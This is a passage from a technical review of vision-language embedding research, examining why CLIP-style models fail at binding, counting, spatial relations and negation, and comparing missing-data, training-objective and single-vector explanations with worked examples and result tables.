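x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ

Each d is a direction that researchers interpret as a concept, and each z is how active that direction is. For any one embedding, almost all the z values are zero. In *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) trained such autoencoders on 600,000 embeddings of COCO images and captions from each of four models, including CLIP and SigLIP 2.

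To find out whether images and text use the same concepts, they gave each concept a modality score:

average activity on images / (average activity on images + average activity on text)

A concept with an average activity of 0.09 on images and 0.01 on text would score 0.9. If the two sides shared their concepts, most scores would be near 0.5. Instead, almost all the activity belonged to concepts with scores near 0 or 1, which respond only to text or only to images.

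CLIP can still match an image with its caption because concepts on the two sides can point in similar directions. Papadimitriou and colleagues measured this with a bridge score. For an image concept i and a text concept j, it is

Bᵢⱼ = (average of zᵢ for an image × zⱼ for its caption) × (cosine similarity of dᵢ and dⱼ)

The score is high when an image concept and a text concept are often active together on matching image-caption pairs and point in similar directions. An image concept for surfboards, for example, was strongly linked to a group of text concepts from related captions. Such links are close to what makes a concept anchored.

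The division between image and text concepts in CLIP, and therefore the number of concepts they share, depends partly on the method used to find them. CLIP places images and texts in separate regions of the embedding space, and the autoencoder keeps only the most active concepts for each input. A concept that has little to do with this separation may therefore be kept for images but dropped for text. *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders* (2026) proves that, under certain technical assumptions, whenever a dictionary of concepts is divided in this way, there is another that is less divided and aligns images and text better. The paper also presents an autoencoder designed to favour shared concepts.

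The autoencoder also recovers rare concepts unreliably. When Papadimitriou and colleagues trained it five times on SigLIP 2's embeddings, the 4,096 concepts matched poorly between runs, with an average similarity of 0.16. The average was 0.92 for the 512 most active concepts, which accounted for about 99% of the activity. Common concepts such as "red" or "two women" appeared in every run, while rare ones such as yaks often did not, so the model may still have a concept that is missing from the autoencoder's dictionary.

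Another method, SpLiCE, uses a dictionary of words, so researchers don't have to interpret unnamed directions. *What Does Prompt Learning Change?* (2026) applies it to CLIP's text embeddings to find out how they change when researchers optimise the prompt. Because every concept SpLiCE finds comes from its dictionary, it can't discover a visual concept for which the dictionary has no word.

### Having a concept and having its name

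Studies of this kind can support three different claims: that a model represents a concept, that people would recognise the concept, and that a word retrieves the right images. A probe or an autoencoder can test the first, but the direction it finds in the model could still group images in a way that makes no sense to anyone.

To test whether people would recognise a concept, researchers show them the images that activate it most. Du and colleagues judged 57 of Gemini's 66 dimensions easy to interpret, compared with 62 of the 66 human ones. People can find something in common among almost any six pictures, so the test needs a control. Dimensions the researchers derived from random vectors had no clear meaning, which suggests the labels for Gemini's dimensions were more than guesses.

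Neither result shows that searching for the concept by name finds images of it. In the binding tests, CLIP's image embeddings contained information about which object was red, but the right caption didn't reliably score higher than the swapped one. Conversely, searching for "without" could retrieve photos of bare-chested men even if a model had no general concept of absence.

The odd-one-out task compares images only with other images, so it doesn't test retrieval. CLIP's score of 60.6% after the transformation is good evidence that its embeddings contain many of the categories people use. To find out whether a word picks out each of those categories, researchers also have to test the text encoder.

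## Three explanations compared: missing data, the training objective and single-vector embeddings

Researchers blame CLIP's failure to link some words to the right images on the captions, the training objective or the use of a single vector per image. Each explanation calls for a different fix and rests on testable premises.

According to the missing-data explanation, a model learns to connect a word with a visible property only from captions that use the word for pictures with that property. People seldom write such captions for counts, positions or absences, so the connection stays weak. If this is right, a model should score higher on properties that captions mention more often, and better captions should raise its scores without any change to the loss.

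According to the training-objective explanation, a model learns only what lowers its loss. In a random batch, the nouns are usually enough to identify the right caption, so using the rest of the caption lowers the loss very little. If so, the model should fail even at things that captions state clearly, and adding hard negatives should help even if the true captions stay the same.

According to the geometric argument, the positions unit vectors need to be in to represent which objects a picture contains prevent them from also representing binding, spatial relations or negation. If so, neither new captions nor a new loss would help as long as each image and each text has one vector.

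### Faithful, omitted and corrupted factors

Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning*, formalise the missing-data argument as a theorem. In their model, a picture and its caption arise from shared factors, such as an object's shape, size and colour. The picture depends on all of them, but the caption may omit some (selection bias) and misreport others (perturbation bias).

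Their example is a photo of a large black cat with the caption "A cat that is red color". The caption omits the size, gets the colour wrong and reports only the shape correctly. If all the captions in a dataset omit size and some get the colour wrong, shape is the only factor they report faithfully.

The theorem replaces CLIP's loss with an idealised one:

L = E‖f(image) − g(text)‖ − ½ [ H(f(image)) + H(g(text)) ]

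The first term is the average distance between an image's vector and its caption's vector. H is entropy, which measures how widely the vectors spread out. The loss is therefore lowest for encoders that place matching pairs together and spread the vectors over all the available space. Cai and colleagues prove that the outputs of such encoders depend only on the faithfully reported factors, which in the example means shape alone.

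Suppose the three factors are independent numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each encoder outputs one number in that range. An encoder that outputs any one factor then has an entropy of 0, so only the distance matters. If both encoders output the shape, every pair matches and the loss is 0. If the image encoder outputs the size, the text encoder cannot match it, so the loss is the average distance between two unrelated numbers, which is 1/3. If both output the colour, and 10% of captions give a random colour, the loss is 0.1 × 1/3 = 0.033. The loss is therefore lowest when both encoders output the shape, even though 90% of captions give the right colour.

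This result depends on each encoder outputting only one number. If each output two, encoders that used only shape would leave most of the space empty, and also encoding colour, which is mostly reliable, would lower the loss. The theorem assumes that the vectors have exactly as many numbers as there are faithful factors, whereas CLIP's vectors have hundreds. Cai and colleagues also point out that their idealised loss and the real one need not have the same best solution.

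They therefore tested the idea with ordinary contrastive losses. In a simulation with ten factors, a small network could recover the reported factors from the embeddings almost perfectly and the omitted ones hardly at all, provided the factors were independent. Results were similar for real photos of objects with known colour, shape, size, camera height and background, when the captions named one to five of these. In computer-generated scenes with related factors, the embeddings still contained some information about omitted factors. For example, when captions gave an object's position, its colour was partly predictable.

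The experiments support the theorem's claim about omission better than its claim about errors. The researchers corrupted a factor by adding noise to it 75% of the time in the simulation and by replacing it with a random value 90% of the time in the photo captions. They didn't test whether an occasional error is enough to make a model drop a factor.

Leaving information out of the text can also help. When the researchers changed the distribution of some factors between training and testing, models classified better if their training text had omitted those factors.

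Cai and colleagues counted how often real captions in LAION-400M mention 146 visual concepts. On average, a colour was mentioned in 2.16% of captions, an object in 1.63% and a type of photo editing in 0.0118%. Two OpenCLIP models trained on this dataset recognised animals and objects better than emotions or personality traits. This fits the theory, but emotions are also harder to see, and the count doesn't account for how often each concept appears in the pictures.

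### Seldom mentioned and never mentioned

In Cai and colleagues' model, captions either always include a factor or never do. Real captions mention most things some of the time, and for a contrastive loss this makes a large difference. Lo (2026), in *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders*, uses a standard result about the scores that minimise such a loss, given unlimited data and a flexible enough model:

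s(image, caption) = log [ P(caption | image) / P(caption) ] + a constant for each image

P(caption) is the caption's frequency among the wrong captions in training. Suppose half of all banana photos show yellow bananas, half show green ones, and writers name the colour 14% of the time. "Yellow banana" then accompanies 14% of the yellow photos and 7% of all the photos, a ratio of 2. If writers name the colour only 0.1% of the time, the percentages fall to 0.1% and 0.05%, but the ratio is still 2. The ideal score for a yellow photo is therefore the same however rarely people write "yellow".

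The benefit of learning the colour does change, because learning it lowers the average loss by about 0.14 × log 2 = 0.097 in the first case and by 0.0007 in the second. If no caption names the colour, learning it doesn't lower the loss at all, and nothing in these captions connects the word with the pictures.

When captions seldom mention a property, the best solution to the training objective still includes it, but a model with limited capacity and training time gains little from learning it. More data of the same kind could help the model learn a property that captions seldom mention, but not one they never mention. OpenCLIP's flat spatial curves show that any such help can be too small to notice, even with two billion pairs.

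### Less information in the caption than in the picture

The image encoder also has to produce its vector without any information about which details the caption will mention. *Two Effects, One Trigger* (Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2024) argues that the best it can do is emphasise what captions usually mention, normally the main object.

A simplified example shows how this works. Let the vector for "banana" be (1, 0) and the vector for "yellow banana" be (0.71, 0.71), with the second number standing for the colour. If 14% of captions name the colour, the average caption vector is 0.86 × (1, 0) + 0.14 × (0.71, 0.71) = (0.96, 0.10). An image vector in this direction has the highest average similarity to its captions, and it gives the colour about a tenth of the object's weight. If 75% of captions name the colour, as with a yellow tomato, the average is (0.78, 0.53), and the colour gets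 about two thirds of the object's weight. (The example ignores the wrong captions in the batch, which can make the colour more useful.)

Schrodi and colleagues measured how much 98 contrastive models emphasize objects over attributes. They calculated how much more similar two images are when they show the same object than when they don't, did the same for attributes, and took half the difference between the two results. Most models were biased towards objects.

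To explain the bias, Schrodi and colleagues point to the chance that a word appears in the caption of a picture it fits. This is the same quantity as relevance in Misra and colleagues' model. Caption writers usually name the main object but only a few of its many attributes. Word frequency doesn't explain the bias, because attribute words were more common than object words in LAION-2B's captions.

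To test this, they made pictures of digits that varied in colour, thickness, size and other respects, and trained five models with different captions. For each model, the captions always named one factor and added another chosen at random. Each model became biased towards the factor its captions always named. This is strong evidence that the captions cause the bias, at least in simple pictures. In a related experiment, captions that named more attributes reduced the bias towards the digit and raised accuracy.

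They also trained CLIP on about 12 million web images, using full captions, half of each caption or a quarter of each caption. Retrieval was clearly better with full captions than with half captions. Truncating captions is cruder than the way people leave things out, but the result shows that lost text matters for real images too.

However, a smaller object bias was not associated with better attribute recognition, especially among models trained on large datasets. Models that recognised objects better usually recognised attributes better too. The imbalance between pictures and captions therefore better explains what a model emphasises than what it can't do.

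### What the objective explains that omission does not

Binding is the best case for telling the two explanations apart. Captions often contain phrases like "red car", so a lack of such phrases can't be the main reason for CLIP's binding errors. The batch argument predicts these errors. It also predicts that swapped captions will help, as they did, and that careful captions alone may not help. When Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained CLIP on COCO without hard negatives, it became worse at recognising word order.

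Adding swapped captions to the batch helps even when the images and true captions stay the same. A defender of the missing-data argument could reply that captions cover the possible combinations unevenly, but that doesn't explain this improvement.

Lo proves a general version of the batch argument for a simplified loss with one wrong caption per image. Take any model that binds correctly and replace its score for each caption with the average over all captions that contain the same words. The new model ignores binding completely, but its loss is higher by at most

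(π + π′) · log 2 + a small term

Here π is the chance that the wrong caption is a swapped version of the right one, and π′ is the chance that a random caption contains the same words. The small term shrinks as captions with other words become easier to reject. If π is 0.001 and the rest is negligible, binding can lower the loss by at most 0.0007. The result holds for any architecture, so a generative model trained with this loss would gain just as little from binding. The formula doesn't apply exactly to CLIP, which compares each image with thousands of wrong captions at once.

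Even a strong reward for rejecting swapped captions may not be enough to teach a model to do it reliably. Lo cites a companion study on COCO in which accuracy on swapped captions rose only from 62% to 70% as their share of the wrong captions rose from 0 to 100%.

Missing data and the objective can also work together. As a rough estimate, the reward for learning a property is m · π · log 2, where m is the share of captions that state the property and π is now the chance that a competing caption differs only in that property. For binding, m is fairly high but π is tiny, and for negation both are tiny in web captions. In Paiss and colleagues' counting experiment, the filtered captions raised m and the extra loss raised π. Because m and π are multiplied, the estimate would explain why combining the two changes helped much more than the sum of their separate gains.

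### The claim that one vector has no room

Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, set aside what training finds and ask whether any arrangement of unit vectors could meet four conditions:

- Content: a picture of a car and a ball is closer to "car" and to "ball" than to the name of any absent object. Pictures of the same object are also closer to each other than to pictures of other objects, even if its colour or position changes.
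- Binding: a red car with a black ball has a different vector from a black car with a red ball, and pictures of red things are closer to "red" than pictures of the same things in other colours.
- Space: pictures with the same objects in different arrangements have different vectors, and pictures that share an arrangement are closer than pictures that don't.
- Negation: "not a chair" is further from "chair" than from any other text, while "not a chair" and "not a penguin" are closer to each other than "chair" and "penguin" are.

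Kang and colleagues argue that a space that meets the content condition can't meet any of the other three. Their main step is a lemma about superposition. They look for the vector of a two-object picture that has the greatest total similarity to the vectors of its two objects, minus its similarity to those of all other objects. If the object vectors are spread evenly, they add up to roughly zero, and the best position is halfway between the two:

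i(car, ball) = [ i(car) + i(ball) ] / ‖i(car) + i(ball)‖

If a picture's vector is the sum of its objects' vectors, and each colored object's vector is the object's own vector plus a small multiple of the vector for the color word, then some different pictures have the same vector. A picture of a red car and a black ball has the vector car + ball + a small multiple of (red + black). A picture of a black car and a red ball has the same sum, so the embedding can't distinguish the two.

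The lemma requires more than the content condition, which requires only that "car" and "ball" score higher than the names of absent objects, not that their total score be as high as possible. Suppose a vector has one number each for car, ball and dog, plus a spare one. Let the picture of a red car with a black ball be (0.70, 0.70, 0, 0.14), and the version with swapped colours (0.70, 0.70, 0, −0.14). Both vectors have length 1, to rounding, and both pictures score 0.70 for "car" and "ball" and 0 for "dog". If each caption has the same vector as its picture, the right caption scores 1.00 and the swapped one 0.96. The margin is small, but the model picks the right caption and still distinguishes the objects that are present from those that are absent.

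The proof also assumes that "red" adds the same vector whatever object it describes. Kang and colleagues show that adding random noise doesn't change the result, but noise is different from a systematic interaction between colour and object, such as multiplying their vectors. Uselis and colleagues' measurements of CLIP support the assumption that object vectors are summed, but not the assumption about colour. Without the colour assumption, a sum of object vectors can preserve the binding of colours to objects.

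In the proofs for space and negation, Kang and colleagues again replace "scores higher" with the stronger condition "scores as high as possible". In the spatial proof, one picture shares a location with a second picture and a spatial relation with a third. Kang and colleagues derive exactly opposite directions for the second and third pictures, so the first can't be close to both. If those directions were (1, 0) and (0, 1) instead, the first picture could be close to both with the direction (0.7, 0.7).

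In the negation proof, the vector for "not a chair" ends up exactly opposite the one for "chair", so "not a chair" and "not a penguin" are no closer than "chair" and "penguin". Suppose instead that the vector for each negated text is 0.6 times the opposite vector, plus 0.8 in an extra coordinate that all negated texts share. If "chair" and "penguin" are at right angles, "not a chair" then has a similarity of −0.6 to "chair", 0 to "penguin" and 0.64 to "not a penguin", as the condition requires. CLIP's text encoder may have something like this shared coordinate, since Sammani and colleagues found a common direction for negated captions and used it for steering.

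### Replies and a possible counterexample

Lo's paper replies directly to Kang and colleagues. It proves that suitable vectors exist if each scene has at most half as many objects as a vector has numbers, which allows up to 256 objects for a vector of 512 numbers. With these vectors, each picture's own caption scores higher than all others, including swapped ones, and the objects in the picture rank above those that aren't in it. Lo reformulates the conditions and doesn't cover negation or spatial relations, so the proof answers only the claim about binding.

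The proof gives each picture and its caption their own shared vector, as in a lookup table. This shows that the vectors exist, but not that a model could learn them. Lo also tests a more realistic scheme that multiplies each object's vector by its attribute's vector and adds the results. With 4,096 numbers per vector, the true caption outscored the swapped one by 1.00 for two objects, 0.50 for four and 0.25 for eight.

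However, this scheme almost never ranked all the objects in a scene above the absent ones. Adding a separate vector for each object solved this but halved the binding margin. Kang and colleagues therefore seem right, at least in this scheme, that content and binding compete for space in a vector, though one vector can still represent both with a trade-off between them.

Current models don't seem to be close to the limit. The binding margin can't exceed the distance between the text vectors of the right and swapped captions. If both captions have a similarity of at least 1 − δ to a neutral caption that lists the same objects and colours without pairing them, that distance is at most 2√(2δ). For a small CLIP model, this limit averaged 0.94 and the actual distance 0.24. Across 18 models, the distance was 25% to 35% of the limit, with NegCLIP the closest.

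Lo does find a geometric limit for nested descriptions, such as "a lamp on a table beside a bed". When a model builds a description's vector by repeatedly combining two parts, each level of nesting halves the margin. In simulations, a vector with 512 numbers could reliably handle only two levels. The limit applies only to models that build their vectors this way, and the proof for vectors of finite length is still missing a step.

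Koishigarina and colleagues' linear map provides a more practical test, since it restored binding on CLEVR while still scoring each match with one inner product. It doesn't strictly meet Kang and colleagues' definition because the matrix A changes the length of the text vectors. But this is easy to fix. If R is the length of the longest transformed text vector, we can add one coordinate to each side:

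text: (At/R, √(1 − ‖At‖²/R²))

image: (i, 0)

Every vector now has length 1, and all the scores are simply divided by R, so the rankings stay the same.

A better objection is that the claim is about basic content and binding together, and the version of the map trained on COCO made CLIP worse at recognising ImageNet objects. The map also makes some errors. It is therefore not a strict counterexample to the theorem, but it contradicts Kang and colleagues' conclusion that re-projecting CLIP's embeddings can't provide the missing abilities.

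The same method helped with spatial relations. Accuracy on What'sUp stayed at 31% with a matrix trained only on binding, but a matrix trained on half of the spatial photos scored 54% on the other half. Kang and colleagues had fine-tuned CLIP on computer-generated scenes and also trained a small network to score CLIP's two vectors. Both attempts scored about 25% on What'sUp, the same as guessing. The training pictures may well explain the difference, since Koishigarina and colleagues trained and tested on the same kind of photos. The failed attempts are therefore weak evidence of a geometric limit.

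### Comparing patches with words

As a remedy, Kang and colleagues keep a vector for every image patch and every text token. They calculate the cosine similarity of each token-patch pair, which gives a grid with a row for each token and a column for each patch. The rows for words like "above" and "not" contain little useful information, so Kang and colleagues replace each of them with a fixed random pattern for that word. A small neural network then turns the grid into a score, and CLIP stays unchanged.

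The table compares the version trained on COCO images with the CLIP model it uses. Scores are percentages.

| | Chance | CLIP | Patch-word grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding, CLEVR | 25.0 | 20.2 | 39.9 |
| Attribution, ARO | 50.0 | 61.8 | 68.1 |
| Space, What'sUp | 25.0 | 30.5 | 63.7 |
| Space, COCO | 50.0 | 48.9 | 72.4 |
| Negation, NegBench COCO | 25.0 | 41.5 | 48.6 |
| Recognising 102 kinds of flower | 1.0 | 67.7 | 43.7 |

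The grid helped most on What'sUp, which makes sense because it preserves the location of each patch. But its training data also included hard negatives for binding, space and negation, so the gains don't come from the architecture alone. Having more vectors wasn't enough by itself. In a version trained on computer-generated scenes, replacing the small convolutional network with a small transformer lowered accuracy on What'sUp from 62.6% to 29.4%. The method also did much worse at naming flowers, and a version adapted to natural sentences improved only from 60.2% to 63.8% on SugarCrepe's swapped objects.

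Other researchers have changed the geometry of the embedding space to handle negation. *HANCLIP* (2026) combines curved (hyperbolic) space with a loss based on angles, and reports better results on negation in four models. Because it changed both the space and the loss, it is unclear which helped. *SpaceVLM* (2025) keeps CLIP's sphere but treats a concept as a region instead of a point. Embeddings of dog images cluster tightly enough that a similarity threshold can separate them from other images, so "no dog" can refer to everything outside the cluster.

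### The explanations across the cases

Differences within a skill also provide some evidence for the missing-data argument. Kamath and colleagues found that models count small numbers better than large ones and handle "on" and "under" better than "left" and "right". In both cases, models do better with the words that captions use more often. But large groups are also harder to count, and "left" is ambiguous, which can confuse a model however often the word appears.

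The table compares the explanations for each case. "Fits" means that the evidence supports an explanation, not that it rules out the others.

| Case | Missing data | Training objective | Single vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute binding | Mostly fails: captions often pair colours with objects | Fits: swapped captions help | Mostly fails: a linear map restores binding in simple scenes |
| Negation | Partly fits: captions with denials help, but models trained on X-ray reports also fail | Fits: setting true and false captions against each other helps | Unproven: steering one text vector helps |
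| Counting to ten | Fits: accurate captions help | Fits: captions with wrong numbers help further | Mostly fails: CLIP learned to count much better with one vector |
| Left, right, on and under | Fits: the words are rare and often ambiguous | Unclear: captions with the opposite preposition barely helped | Unclear: a linear map helps, and a patch-word grid scores higher |
| Before and after | Fits CLIP, but not Molmo | Untested | Untested |
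| Other viewpoints | Plausible but untested | Untested | Fails for generative models, which struggle despite having many vectors |
| Typical colours | Fails in its simplest form: CLIP learns colours that captions seldom state | Fits: colour helps to match pictures with nouns | No failure to explain |
| Unmentioned ethnicity | Fits, but the mix of people in the photos may matter more | Untested | Untested |
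| Unusual numbers of legs | Fits: text and pictures both favour the usual number | Untested | Fails: the models that make this error have many vectors |
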